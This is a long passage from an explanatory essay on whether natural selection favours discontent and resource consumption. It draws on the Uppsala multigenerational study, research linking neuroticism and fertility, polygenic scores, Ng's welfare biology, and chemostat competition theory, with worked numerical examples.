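The descendants of small families were more successful. Children from families of one or two children later had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than those from families of seven or more, and incomes 0.21 standard deviations higher. The benefit of having few siblings was greatest in well-off families. Some of these advantages lasted to the parents' great-grandchildren, but they shrank over the generations. The parents' social class explained 11.2% of the variation in their children's education,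 3.2% in their grandchildren's and 1.6% in their great-grandchildren's.

These successful descendants did not have more children. To estimate each baby's long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues worked out how many more children each of that person's descendants living in 2009 could expect to have. They counted a child's expected births at one half, a grandchild's at one quarter and so on, because each generation shares half as many of the person's genes as the last. Each extra child a person had raised this estimate by about the same amount, in richer and poorer families alike. If smaller families led to more descendants later, the estimate should have been highest for people with a moderate number of children.

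This study also dealt with health better than most, because Goodman and colleagues adjusted for each baby's birth weight and for whether it was premature or a twin. An extra kilogram of birth weight went with an estimated fitness 0.13 standard deviations higher. After these adjustments, people from the highest social class still had estimated fitness 0.10 standard deviations higher than the children of unskilled workers. People from families of seven or more children had estimated fitness 0.12 standard deviations higher than those from families of one or two. Being born into a richer family therefore helped a little, partly because poorer men were more often childless, but being born into a smaller family did not.

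By 2009, the great-grandchildren of the higher-class parents had had fewer children than those of the lower-class parents, mostly because people in the richer lines had children later, so their youngest generations were less complete. Earlier births give a type an advantage in a growing population, as in the example of the dividing organisms, but a disadvantage in a shrinking one. A line that shrinks by 10% each generation keeps 66% of its size after a century if a generation lasts 25 years, and 69% if it lasts 28.

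The study covers one part of Sweden in a century without famine. Inherited wealth might still save a family line in a rare disaster that Sweden didn't experience in that time. But the advantages would have to last until the disaster came, and in Uppsala most of them faded within three generations.

### Inheriting wealth and inheriting the drive for it

Even where the rich have more children, the drive for wealth becomes more common only if it helped make them rich and their children inherit that drive. A man who marries young because his father left him a farm can pass on the farm without passing on ambition. The drive may also be much the same in everyone. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest that people may share adaptations that adjust their behaviour to their own strength or intelligence. In that case, high-status men would differ from others in those abilities, and their larger families would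 not make the population more ambitious.

Gregory Clark nevertheless built a theory of economic growth on the inheritance of such traits. *Urbanization, Health and Income in Malthusian Europe* summarises his argument that, for centuries before the Industrial Revolution, the larger families of the rich favoured "the culture, and perhaps even the genes" of people oriented towards economic success. He reasons that the average person in a nearly constant population had two surviving children, so groups that had more must have made up a growing share. He dates this selection in England back to at least 1250 and argues that elsewhere selection sometimes favoured success in violence instead.

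The twofold difference in the wills makes this sound very fast. If ambition bred true and doubled a person's number of surviving children, ambitious people would grow from one in a thousand to half the population in about ten generations. But most ambitious people don't become rich, and children only partly resemble their parents. A more realistic estimate of the change in average ambition per generation is

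change = h² × a × b × v

in which h² is the share of the differences in ambition that children inherit, a is the correlation between ambition and wealth, b is the correlation between wealth and surviving children, and v is the standard deviation of family size divided by its average. The formula assumes that ambition affects family size only through wealth, and it gives the change in standard deviations of ambition.

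| | h² | a | b | v | Change over 22 generations (1250 to 1800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker links | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 standard deviations |
| Stronger links | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 standard deviations |

The average person in 1800 would be more ambitious than about 62% of people in 1250 in the first case, and about 91% in the second. Both changes would be half as large if ambition made only men richer. The values of h² and a here are guesses, because wills contain no information about temperament. Clark's theory could therefore describe a large change or one too small to matter.

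The economist Tyler Cowen, who admires Clark's work, wrote in *Are the British genetically capitalist?* (Marginal Revolution, 2007) that this paper had not convinced him. Clark himself asked whether the growth of cities might have reversed the process and favoured the poor. If wealthier people moved to crowded towns where disease killed more of their children, they could have left fewer descendants than poor villagers.

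Higher-status people also had more surviving children among foragers, gardeners and herders, so this link alone can't explain why industry began in England. Clark's argument works only if England was different, either because economic success did more to increase the number of surviving children there or because children inherited more of what produced that success.

Galor and Moav's *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth* (2002) also argues that the struggle for survival favoured traits that later helped economies grow. Brown University's *New theory explains economic growth in terms of evolutionary biology* (2002) describes the trait as a genetic predisposition to raise children carefully, which differs from a desire to accumulate.

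Careful parents could come to outnumber others even though they spend more on each child. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary family earns 12 units of income and feeding a child takes 4, so it raises three children. A careful family spends another unit on teaching each child. If the parents earn 18 units because their own parents taught them, they can raise 3.6 children. Careful families would then grow from one in a thousand to half the population in about 38 generations.

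This works only while income limits the number of children a family can raise. If both families decide to have two children, the careful one is still richer but has no more descendants. Galor and Moav's theory also depends on the predisposition being heritable, and neither the wills nor the Uppsala registers contain genetic data that could test this. The results from the 33 societies give the theory limited support at best, since high-status men's children were only slightly more likely to survive. However, careful rearing might have helped those children more once they had grown up.

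## Do discontented people have more children?

English wills and Swedish registers record who was rich and who had children, but not who was dissatisfied. To find out whether discontent itself is spreading, researchers have to measure people's temperaments, count their children, and check whether the children inherit those temperaments.

### Measuring discontent

Most studies use neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious, moody and easily upset, which is one of the "Big Five" personality traits. It is a poor measure of discontent. One large American survey scored it by asking people how well the words "moody", "worrying", "nervous" and "calm" described them. A farmer who calmly plans to double his herd would score low, although he wants more than he has.

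The alternatives have other faults. Life satisfaction comes closer to measuring discontent, because people judge their lives against their own standards, but their answers also depend on their circumstances, including the children they already have. Depressive symptoms include loss of energy, so many people who have them have stopped striving. Questions about achievement identify people who strive, but a cheerful mountaineer would score as high as a frustrated one.

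*The Evolutionary Fitness of Personality Traits in a Small-Scale Subsistence Society* (Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues, 2014) reports on 632 Tsimane adults in Bolivia who answered 43 questions about themselves in their own language. Those who scored higher on neuroticism tended to score lower on industriousness, with a correlation of −0.27. The popular argument that discontent drives people to pursue resources would lead us to expect the opposite.

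Children seem to inherit part of their parents' neuroticism. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences. In *Heritability and Fitness Correlates of Personality in the Ache* (2013), Bailey, Walker and colleagues report that heritability estimates for the Big Five personality traits, which include neuroticism, usually lie between 0.3 and 0.7 in Western samples. They found similar values among the Ache of Paraguay, who lived entirely by hunting and gathering until the 1970s, but they couldn't separate the effects of genes from those of a shared home.

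Among the Tsimane, the heritability of neuroticism was only 8%, compared with 60% for extraversion. The questionnaire may explain part of the difference. Answers to the neuroticism questions agreed so poorly with one another (a reliability of 0.37, where 1 is perfect) that chance probably accounted for over half the variation in scores. Dividing 8% by 0.37 to correct for this gives a heritability of about 22% for the underlying trait, which is low but enough for selection to act on.

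### Co-wives in Senegal

The best evidence for the argument comes from four farming villages in Senegal, where women had five children on average and many men had two wives. *Personality and reproductive success in a high-fertility human population* (Alvergne, Jokela and Lummaa, 2010) reports on 65 families there. Women with above-median neuroticism had 12% more living children than the other women, after adjustment for age and for whether a woman was a first, second or only wife. When two wives of the same man differed in neuroticism, the more neurotic one tended to have more children. This comparison is useful because the two women share a husband and his wealth, but it included very few families.

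Alvergne and colleagues suggest that neurotic women may be more competitive and want to have more babies than their co-wives. If so, discontent would be leading them to have more children, and they would be comparing themselves with a neighbour, as in Rayo and Becker's model. But Alvergne and colleagues also suggest that neurotic women may just have sex more often, which leads to more births where few people use modern contraception. The study didn't test either explanation.

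More neurotic women had more children, but in poorer families, which the researchers identified by their traditional houses, their young children were thinner. Children whose mothers were in the top quarter for neuroticism had a body mass index 18% lower than those whose mothers were in the bottom quarter. In richer families, there was no clear difference. Thin children in Senegal are more likely to die, so Alvergne and colleagues multiplied each woman's number of children by their estimated chance of surviving to age five. On this measure, women with a middling level of neuroticism did best.

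The evidence for this peak is weak, because the sample included only 74 women and the result was barely statistically significant. If the peak is real, selection in these villages would work against very anxious women as well as very calm ones.

Neuroticism didn't predict how many children the men had, but extraversion did. Men who were more outgoing than the median had 14% more children, apparently because they were more likely to be well off and to have a second wife.

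### Hunters and gardeners in South America

Among the Tsimane, who hunt, fish and grow crops, men who were more neurotic had fewer children. The effect, measured on a scale similar to a correlation, was −0.17 for births and −0.15 for surviving children, after adjustment for age, schooling and region. For women, both figures were within 0.01 of zero.

UC Santa Barbara's *Studying the Evolutionary Benefit of Personality Traits* reports that outgoing, less anxious women had more children if they lived near town. In more remote villages, women with the same personality had about as many children as other women, or fewer. Outgoing, open and industrious men had more children wherever they lived.

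Health may partly explain this, as well as the link between status and family size. Michael Gurven, who led the research, points out that people in good physical condition are healthier and more likely to be outgoing. The Tsimane population has also been growing unusually fast, doubling about every 17 years, and boldness may be more advantageous in those conditions than in a crowded territory.

The Ache study found that extraverted men had more children than other men of their age, but neuroticism didn't predict family size in either sex. This is weak evidence that neuroticism makes no difference. Only 110 people described themselves, and on three of the five traits their descriptions were unrelated to those of an anthropologist who had known the community for decades. His ratings covered 66 men and included only one question about neuroticism.

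### Does mood affect family size, or family size mood?

A questionnaire given to parents can't show whether anxious people had more children or whether having more children made them anxious. Alvergne and colleagues argue against the second possibility because older women in the villages they studied had more children but were no more neurotic. This evidence is indirect, since neuroticism might otherwise have fallen with age, and having children might have offset that fall.

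In *Personality and having children: a two-way relationship* (2009), Markus Jokela and colleagues followed young adults in Finland to separate the effect of personality on having children from the effect of having children on personality. People high in neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions, were as likely as others to become parents, but less likely to have more than one child. Having children also raised parents' neuroticism, especially if it was already high. A survey that measures personality late in life should therefore make neuroticism look better for fertility than it is.

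Even so, neurotic people had slightly fewer children in the largest American survey data. *Reproductive Behavior and Personality Traits of the Five Factor Model* (Jokela, Alvergne and colleagues, 2011) combined two surveys, covering 15,729 adults with an average age of 53. An increase of one standard deviation in neuroticism was associated with 0.06 fewer children for women and 0.04 fewer for men, though the men's result could be due to chance. Extraverted people had more children, and this effect was larger. Jokela and colleagues also checked whether people with middling neuroticism had the most children, as in Senegal, and found no such pattern.

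For men and women combined, the difference was 0.05 children out of an average of about 2.5, or 2%. If neuroticism causes this difference and has a heritability of 0.4, selection would lower average neuroticism by 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take 125 generations, or about 3,100 years.

Such projections assume that the link between a trait and fertility stays the same, as *Genotype × Cohort Interaction on Completed Fertility and Age at First Birth* (Briley, Harden and Tucker-Drob, 2014) cautions. That link may change even within one lifetime. *Personality traits increasingly important for male fertility* (Skirbekk and Blekesaune, 2014) found, in a Norwegian survey of 7,017 people, that neurotic men had fewer children only if they were born after 1956. Differences in income, education and whether the men had partners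 didn't explain the change. But *Birth-Cohort Effects in the Association Between Personality and Fertility* (Jokela, 2012) found no consistent trend among Americans born between 1914 and 1974. At any given age, each additional standard deviation of neuroticism lowered the odds of having another child by about 3% in both sexes.

Sweden provides the strongest test for men, because psychologists there assessed almost every young man for military service before he was likely to have children. *The Prospective Power of Personality Factors for Family Formation and Dissolution Processes* (Peters, 2025) linked these assessments to the later families of 651,790 men born from 1963 to 1979. The psychologists rated each man from 1 to 5 for emotional stability, which is roughly the opposite of neuroticism, and for social maturity, which includes extraversion, responsibility and independence.

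Men with the lowest rating for social maturity went on to have 1.37 children on average, while those with the highest had 2.03. The pattern was similar for emotional stability, and the less stable men were less likely to marry and more likely to remain childless. Comparing brothers didn't change the results much.

Peters also found that income and education accounted for much of the difference. Emotionally unstable men earned less and had smaller families, contrary to the popular argument. The psychologists knew each man's intelligence score when they rated him, which might have influenced their ratings, but the results were similar when Peters adjusted for the scores.

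Results elsewhere in Europe are mixed. In Germany, neuroticism was not linked to the likelihood of having a child, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research (MPIDR, 2023). In Serbia, a study of 255 people over 50 found that those with higher "emotionality" had more children, PsyPost reports. Emotionality comes from a different personality model, and PsyPost describes the people who scored highly on it as more sensitive, which need not mean more dissatisfied.

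### Do strivers have larger families?

Someone can strive without being anxious, so the argument might still hold for ambition. The Tsimane again provide some support, as more industrious men had more surviving children (an effect of 0.18), even though they tended to have their first child later. The benefit seemed to level off and then reverse, but the fitted curve peaks at an industriousness of about 1.06 on a standardised scale, above the men's average of 0.39, so most men would have gained from being more industrious. However, the bend in the curve is uncertain, and the overall link was weaker for women and could be due to chance.

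In modern societies, the answer depends on which kind of striving researchers measure. In Finland, adolescents who liked to lead were more likely to have children as adults. But persistent people, who keep working at a task despite frustration, were less likely to have children, regardless of their education. Jokela and colleagues also describe an American study from 1983 in which women with a strong drive to achieve had more children if they valued family life highly, but not if they valued a career more.

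The results for conscientiousness, which includes self-discipline and the pursuit of goals, suggest that this choice has become harder for women. Among American women born in the 1920s, the trait had no effect on fertility. Among those born in the 1960s, each standard deviation increase in conscientiousness lowered the odds of having another child by 12%. Jokela attributes this change partly to the growth of careers outside the home. Differences in education and social background accounted for over a third of it. Conscientious men had about as many children as other men throughout.

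An inherited tendency to strive may therefore have become less common among women just as striving became more useful for earning money. Even this depends on whether conscientiousness, or something associated with it, lowers fertility, and on whether women's careers and families continue to conflict.

### What genetic scores add

Questionnaires measure what people are like after a lifetime of experience. Genetic scores, also called polygenic scores, start from DNA, which having children cannot change. To make one, researchers compare the genomes of many thousands of people and estimate how strongly each common genetic variant is associated with a trait. They then add up the variants a person carries:

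score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …

Here x is the number of copies of a variant the person has (0, 1 or 2), and b is the variant's estimated effect. Suppose one variant raises the score for depression by 0.02 per copy and another lowers it by 0.01. For someone with two copies of the first and one of the second, these variants add 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 to the score. Most variants have tiny effects, so a useful score combines many of them. If people with high scores have more children, the variants that raise the score should become more common in the next generation.

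In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (2022), David Hugh-Jones and Abdel Abdellaoui compared 33 such scores with the family sizes of 409,629 British people in UK Biobank, a large medical database. People whose scores predicted more education, higher earnings or better health tended to have fewer children. Those whose scores predicted a higher risk of major depression tended to have slightly more.

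The variants that spread generally predict lower earnings, so greater resources don't appear to explain this result, even though it seems to match what the popular argument predicts. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that the direction of selection reversed once they compared people who had their first child at the same age. Like Gary Becker's, their explanation relies on the earnings that parents give up, since people who expect to earn less lose less by starting a family early. Variants linked to depression could therefore spread because they also go with leaving school sooner, even if low mood itself doesn't increase family size.

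Selection of this kind is slow. In *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (2016), Jonathan Beauchamp estimated that selection was reducing Americans' genetic tendency towards education by about a month and a half of schooling per generation, while actual schooling was rising much faster. The seven genetic scores he studied didn't include one for neuroticism or depression. In *Evidence of directional and stabilizing selection in contemporary humans* (2018), Jaleal Sanjak and colleagues also found fairly weak selection among UK Biobank participants, favouring those near the middle of the range for many traits.

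All results from UK Biobank come from volunteers, the 5.5% who joined out of about nine million people invited. They were healthier and better off than the general population, and this kind of selection can create a link that doesn't exist outside the sample.

For example, suppose that half of 4,000 people have high genetic scores for depression and half have low ones, and that half of each group have large families, so the score is unrelated to family size. Suppose also that 10% of people with a low score and a small family volunteer, but only 4% of everyone else does, because either low mood or a large family deters most people who would otherwise volunteer.

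| | Volunteers with small families | Volunteers with large families | Share with large families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score for depression | 100 | 40 | 29% |
| High score for depression | 40 | 40 | 50% |

A researcher who studied only the volunteers would conclude that genes for depression increase family size. Other patterns of volunteering would hide a real effect or reverse it. Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to volunteers who resemble the missing people, but only if they know how the missing people differ.

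A score can also reflect upbringing. Parents provide a home as well as genes, so a variant that affects how parents behave may predict their children's lives without acting through the children's own temperament. Comparing siblings reduces this problem, because each child inherits a random selection of each parent's variants.

### Why most people feel slightly good

If discontent had been a consistent advantage in the past, people should feel bad, or at least dissatisfied, most of the time, but they mostly say they don't. Ed and Carol Diener, in *Most People Are Happy* (1996), found that average reported well-being was above the neutral point in 86% of the 43 countries for which they had nationally representative surveys.

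In *Why People Are in a Generally Good Mood* (2015), Ed Diener and three colleagues reviewed evidence that people usually feel mildly good when nothing much is happening, even in very hard circumstances. They call this the positive mood offset and suggest that selection favoured it. A person in a mildly good mood is more inclined to explore, plan, make friends and look for a mate. Someone who felt nothing until they were hungry would start looking for food later and with fewer allies.

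On this account, Thag's good mood after a successful hunt might lead him to meet the neighbouring clan rather than stay in the cave. Diener and colleagues also cite links between good mood, health and fertility. As with the Tsimane results, these links are hard to interpret because health can improve both mood and fertility, and Diener and colleagues list further evidence that their hypothesis needs. People may also overstate their happiness in surveys because admitting to unhappiness can be embarrassing.

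Average mood is good, but it isn't as good as it could be. Econlib (2005) quotes Randolph Nesse's question of why selection didn't raise mood further long ago, if good mood is heritable and helps people to function well. The writer Will Wilkinson replied that functioning well by human standards may not mean leaving more descendants. A commenter, Barkley Rosser, suggested that people who are usually somewhat happy can still become unhappy when something goes wrong, which pushes them to put it right, and that permanent bliss would remove this signal.

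In Rosser's answer, discontent has a function but isn't the normal state. This answer also fits the model of the shifting reference point, which doesn't specify how people feel on average.

### Should suffering outweigh enjoyment?

In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that animals in nature probably experience more suffering than enjoyment. Most animals produce far more young than can survive, so failure is much more common than success. If success brings enjoyment and failure brings suffering, total suffering should usually exceed total enjoyment unless the enjoyment is far more intense.

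Ng's reasoning also takes account of the fact that feelings use up energy and attention. In a simplified version, an animal succeeds with probability p. Success brings enjoyment of intensity E, and failure brings suffering of intensity S. The animal's motivation depends on the gap between them, E + S. Selection should produce the required gap at the lowest average cost,

pC(E) + (1 − p)C(S)

where C is the cost of a feeling of a given intensity. The cost is lowest when

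pC′(E) = (1 − p)C′(S)

where C′ is the extra cost of making a feeling slightly more intense. If success is rare, the animal seldom has to pay for enjoyment, so selection should make success feel more intense than failure. Whether that makes up for its rarity depends on how quickly the cost of intense feelings rises.

Ng originally concluded that suffering would exceed enjoyment if failure was more common than success and the resources needed to produce a feeling rose faster than its intensity, at the same rate for enjoyment and suffering. Zach Groff and Ng corrected an error in this derivation in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019). After the correction, these assumptions alone no longer determine whether suffering exceeds enjoyment.

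The simplified version shows why. Suppose the burden of a feeling equals its intensity raised to the power a, and an animal succeeds one time in ten and needs a gap of 10.

| Power a | Intensity of enjoyment | Intensity of suffering | Average enjoyment | Average suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9.88 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 7.50 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

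In all three rows, the cost rises faster than the intensity and failure is nine times as common as success. Yet enjoyment far exceeds suffering in the first row, the two are equal in the second, and suffering is three times as great in the third. When intense feelings become very costly, selection can't make the rare success enjoyable enough to balance the many failures. Groff and Ng's illustration also suggests that the balance may lean more towards suffering in animals with more intense experiences.

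Nobody has measured how much these feelings burden an animal, so we can't use the corrected model to determine which row describes a frog or a person. The model also leaves out the long stretches when an animal is neither succeeding nor failing, which is when people report their mildly good moods. But it undermines the idea that selection must produce animals motivated mainly by misery. Where success is rare, rewarding it with strong pleasure burdens an animal less than punishing failure with equally strong pain, because the pain would occur nearly every day.

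## Does competition raise a population's use of resources?

Even if discontented people came to outnumber contented ones, the population as a whole might not use more resources. As in the valley described earlier, a population can use more only if it finds resources that nobody is using yet.

### Lotka's spare energy

The American biophysicist Alfred Lotka (1922) centred a short paper, *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, on this condition. He argued that organisms compete above all for available energy, so selection favours those that capture it best and use it to preserve their species. The total flow of energy through living things stays the same if organisms only take energy from their competitors, but if some energy is going unused, a type that can tap it will spread and the total will rise.

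Faster turnover can have the same effect. Lotka calculated that American farms produced enough food for about 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested two a year instead of one, the average amount standing in the fields would stay the same, but the land would feed twice as many people.

Sciubba (2011), in *What did Lotka really say?*, points out that Lotka used "available" energy to mean energy that can do work, not energy in general. A warm sea, for example, contains an enormous amount of heat, but fish can't use that heat as food.

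Lotka wrote that it was "not lawful to infer immediately" that evolution maximises the flow of energy, because selection can only act on the types that arise. He still thought it probable, because organisms vary so much that a suitable type should arise sooner or later. He also accepted that where the supply of energy is limited, the organisms that use it most economically have the advantage.

Some later writers have gone further. Van Valen, in *Energy and Evolution*, proposed as a law that natural selection maximises the energy organisms use for growth and reproduction. Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, writes that Lotka's idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. Those laws imply that every organism needs energy, but not that the one that takes in the most will leave the most descendants. In the earlier example, a tit that fed for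 eight extra hours a day took in more energy than one that fed for four, but was less likely to survive the winter.

The principle also does not determine how much each individual uses. The flow through a population is the number of individuals multiplied by what each one takes on average, so it can double because each one takes twice as much or because there are twice as many of them.

### Winning on less

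Biologists often study competition for a limited supply in a chemostat, a stirred vessel into which fresh food drips at a steady rate while the same volume of liquid, microbes included, drains out. Let R be the amount of food in each litre. The microbes grow at the rate

growth = mR / (K + R)

where m is their fastest possible growth rate and K is the food level at which they grow at half that rate. They also die or wash out at a rate D. A population holds steady when growth equals loss:

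mR / (K + R) = D

Multiplying out gives mR = DK + DR, and so the break-even level of food is

R* = KD / (m − D)

Above this level the population grows and eats the food down, and below it the population shrinks.

Suppose a fast type has m = 1 per day and K = 10, a thrifty type has m = 0.5 and K = 1, and both lose 0.2 of their numbers per day. The fast type breaks even at 10 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 2.5 units of food, and the thrifty type at 1 × 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67.

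| Food level | Growth of fast type per day | Growth of thrifty type per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

While food is plentiful, the fast type outgrows the thrifty type. But as both types multiply, they deplete the food. At 2.5 units of food, the fast type stops growing, while the thrifty type still doubles every four or five days. The thrifty type keeps growing until only 0.67 units are left. At that level, the fast type's numbers halve about every five days until it dies out.

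A type can therefore have the advantage in an empty environment and still lose. At 20 units of food, a member of the fast type would produce 0.67 / 0.2 = 3.3 offspring over its average lifetime, and a member of the thrifty type only 2.4. But Smith and Thieme (2013), in *Chemostats and Epidemics*, showed that in models of this kind, when lifetime offspring and break-even level favour different types, the type with the lower break-even level wins. The same equations describe strains of a disease that compete for hosts, and the strain that can persist on the fewest uninfected people wins.

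Heavier losses can reverse the result. If predators or drainage remove more than about 44% of both types per day, neither type can reduce the food below 8 units, and the fast type grows faster above that level. Frequent disasters that leave food uneaten should favour the fast type for the same reason.

The name "thrifty" is slightly misleading, because this type leaves nothing for others. It wins by continuing to take food after its rival can no longer live on what remains. It both needs little and takes all it can, though the popular argument treats these as opposites.

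### How well the rule holds

Hansen and Hubbell (1980), in *Single-Nutrient Microbial Competition*, tested the rule with bacteria that needed the amino acid tryptophan. They measured each strain on its own, calculated its break-even level, and then put the strains together in a chemostat. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* had a slightly higher maximum growth rate than *Escherichia coli* (0.91 against 0.81 per hour), but it needed about a hundred times as much tryptophan to reach half its maximum rate (its K), and it lost, as they had predicted. In a second contest, two strains of *E. coli* had the same K, and the one with the higher maximum growth rate won, again as predicted, because a higher maximum rate also lowers the break-even level. When Hansen and Hubbell slowed the faster strain with an antibiotic until the break-even levels were nearly equal, both strains persisted.

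Gallego and Narwani (2022) report in *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* that about three quarters of the tests in a later meta-analysis supported the theory behind this rule. Most work had used simple communities in laboratories, so they filled 16 outdoor tubs with lake water and, for ten weeks, either kept the algae short of light, nitrogen or phosphorus or gave them a balanced supply. Break-even levels measured in the laboratory predicted fairly well which species would become more common, though largely because one species, *Desmodesmus armatus*, did well in several treatments. Its break-even levels evolved within about 70 generations.

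The rule works less well for bigger organisms, at least in theory. Ju and DeAngelis (2008), in *The R\*, rule and energy flux in a plant-nutrient ecosystem*, modelled trees that divided their energy between leaves, roots and wood. The trees that could live on the least nutrient put the most into their roots, but neither they nor the trees with the highest energy intake outcompeted the others. Trees also compete for light, and roots don't help a tree escape its neighbour's shade.

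Far more species also coexist in nature than competition for one resource should allow. Reeves and colleagues (2004) contrast the single winner of chemostat experiments with the many kinds of plankton in large bodies of water. This may be partly because the species best at living on little nitrogen is not the best at living on little phosphorus.

John DeLong nevertheless defended Lotka's principle in *The maximum power principle predicts the outcomes of two-species competition experiments* (2008), which reanalysed published experiments and found that the principle predicted the winners. This result conflicts with the lowest-resource rule less than it seems to. At 0.67 units of food, the thrifty type in the table grows at 0.20 per day and the fast type at 0.06, so if both turn food into growth equally well, the thrifty type also captures about three times as much energy. The thrifty type therefore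 has more power, unless power means the energy a type could extract from a full food supply rather than a depleted one. An experiment in which the winner captures more energy under competition can't show which rule is right.

### How much the population takes in total

In the chemostat, food flows in at a rate DS, where S is its level in the fresh supply, and drains away at a rate DR. The microbes must eat the difference:

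total use = D(S − R*)

If S is 20, the fast type living alone eats 0.2 × 17.5 = 3.5 units a day, and the thrifty type eats 3.87, so competition has raised total use by about 10%. Total use can never exceed the 4 units a day that flow in, even if better competitors arrive later.

The result is different if the food is alive. Suppose a pasture can hold up to 100 tonnes of grass. When it holds G tonnes, the grass grows by 0.4 × G × (1 − G/100) tonnes a week. Each kind of grazer in the table can maintain its population on less grass than the kind before it, and so replaces that kind.

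| Grass left standing (tonnes) | Grass eaten per week (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 80 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 1.9 |

Replacing the first grazer with the second raises consumption, because shorter grass has more room to grow. After that, each new winner leaves so little grass that the pasture produces less. The last grazer has beaten all the others, yet it eats less than a third as much as the first, and if the grazers are otherwise alike, its population is also less than a third as large. Resource use therefore seems to rise at every step when judged by how little grass is left, although the amount of grass eaten rises and then falls.

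Marsland, Cui and Mehta (2019), in *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle*, found that the first kind of measure rises in a wide range of models. In these models, a community settles into the state that disturbs its environment least, among the states where none of the available types can grow. If a newcomer can still grow there, whether it migrated in or arose by mutation, it disturbs the environment further until it can't. The basic result requires that types affect one another's growth symmetrically, so it needs adjusting when, for example, one microbe lives on another's waste.

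Experiments on total production are less clear. Briddon, Estevens and Ghedini (2025), in *Evolution Under Competition Increases Population Production*, grew marine algae for four and a half months, either with their own kind or with other species. Porous bags kept the species apart but let nutrients pass. One species was outcompeted early. The other three evolved to produce a greater total volume of cells under both treatments, some through larger populations and some through larger cells. They also sustained more photosynthesis relative to respiration when crowded, which suggests they were capturing energy their ancestors would have missed.

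However, *Eco-evolutionary dynamics between multiple competitors reduce phytoplankton coexistence* reports that evolution among several competing algae had only a limited effect on the whole community's productivity. Losses among neighbouring species can offset one species' gain in production.

The ecologist Robert MacArthur predicted that as a community matures and new species replace old ones, it wastes less energy, counting both uneaten food and the energy used for upkeep. *Testing MacArthur's minimisation principle* (2018) found that older communities used more energy for upkeep, with no clear pattern in how well they exploited their food. *Community efficiency during succession* found general trends in algae that fitted MacArthur's theory, although waste did not change steadily. Neither result supports a simple rule that competition makes communities extract ever more from the same environment.

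### Speed or yield

So far we have assumed that each type turns food into growth equally well. But many microbes face a rate-yield trade-off, in which taking up a resource faster means getting less growth from each unit of it. Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer (2001), in *Cooperation and Competition in the Evolution of ATP-Producing Pathways*, explained the trade-off through ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. A cell can make about 30 molecules of ATP from one of glucose by respiring, but only two by fermenting. A cell that does both, however, can make ATP faster than one that only respires. The trade-off arises because breaking down sugar releases energy that a cell can either store in ATP or give off to drive the reaction forward. The more energy it stores, the slower the reaction runs, and if it stored all of the energy, the reaction would stop.

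In the chemostat, yield doesn't affect who wins. If each unit of food produces Y units of growth, the population settles at

N = Y(S − R*)

but R* depends only on how fast the type grows and dies. Suppose the thrifty type, which has Y = 1, gives rise to a wasteful mutant that grows a little faster (m = 0.6) but gets only a quarter as much growth from its food. The mutant breaks even at 0.5 units instead of 0.67, so it takes over.

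| | Thrifty type | Wasteful mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even level of food | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Population | 19.3 | 4.9 |
| Food used per day by each unit of population | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Total food used per day | 3.87 | 3.90 |

Each individual now takes four times as much, which is close to what the popular argument predicts about individuals. But the population has shrunk by three quarters, so its total consumption has risen by less than 1%.

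The efficient type loses because the sugar it saves is available to all the cells, including the mutant. In Pfeiffer and colleagues' simulations, efficient cells could evolve where cells and food did not mix freely, so that the sugar a cell saved mostly fed its own offspring. They suggested that this advantage may have helped multicellular life to begin.

MacLean and Gudelj (2006), in *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast*, made a yeast strain that only respired compete with one that also fermented. In a chemostat, the wasteful fermenting strain drove out the efficient one. When they grew the yeast in batches, moving some to fresh food at intervals, the two strains could coexist. They traced both results to the intermediate products of sugar metabolism, which changed the balance between speed and efficiency as the sugar ran down. So even well-mixed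 competitors don't always end up wasteful if their food comes in bursts.

Bachmann and colleagues (2013), in *Availability of public goods shapes the evolution of competing metabolic strategies*, separated cells of *Lactococcus lactis*, a bacterium used to make cheese, by shaking them into a mixture of watery droplets in oil. They used so few cells that each droplet's population usually grew from a single cell. After the cells had grown, the researchers pooled the droplets and started again. Over repeated rounds, slower-growing strains with higher yields evolved. Their mutations changed how they took up glucose and what they turned it into.

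Separate droplets favour efficient cells, as an invented example shows. Suppose fast cells double every hour and efficient cells every hour and a half, and that one droplet contains enough sugar to make 64 fast cells or 128 efficient ones. In a shared flask full of fast cells, with the same amount of sugar per founding cell, the sugar runs out after six hours, when each fast cell has left 64 descendants and each efficient cell only 16. In separate droplets, the fast cells still stop at 64, but the efficient ones reach 128 after ten and a half hours. If one cell in a thousand is efficient at the start, efficient cells make up half the population after about ten rounds in droplets.

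Timing matters as much as separation here. If someone pooled the droplets after six hours, the fast cells would lead by 64 to 16, as they did in the flask. The efficient cells catch up only after nine hours. Selection favours saving resources when the saver's own descendants get what is left and have time to use it.

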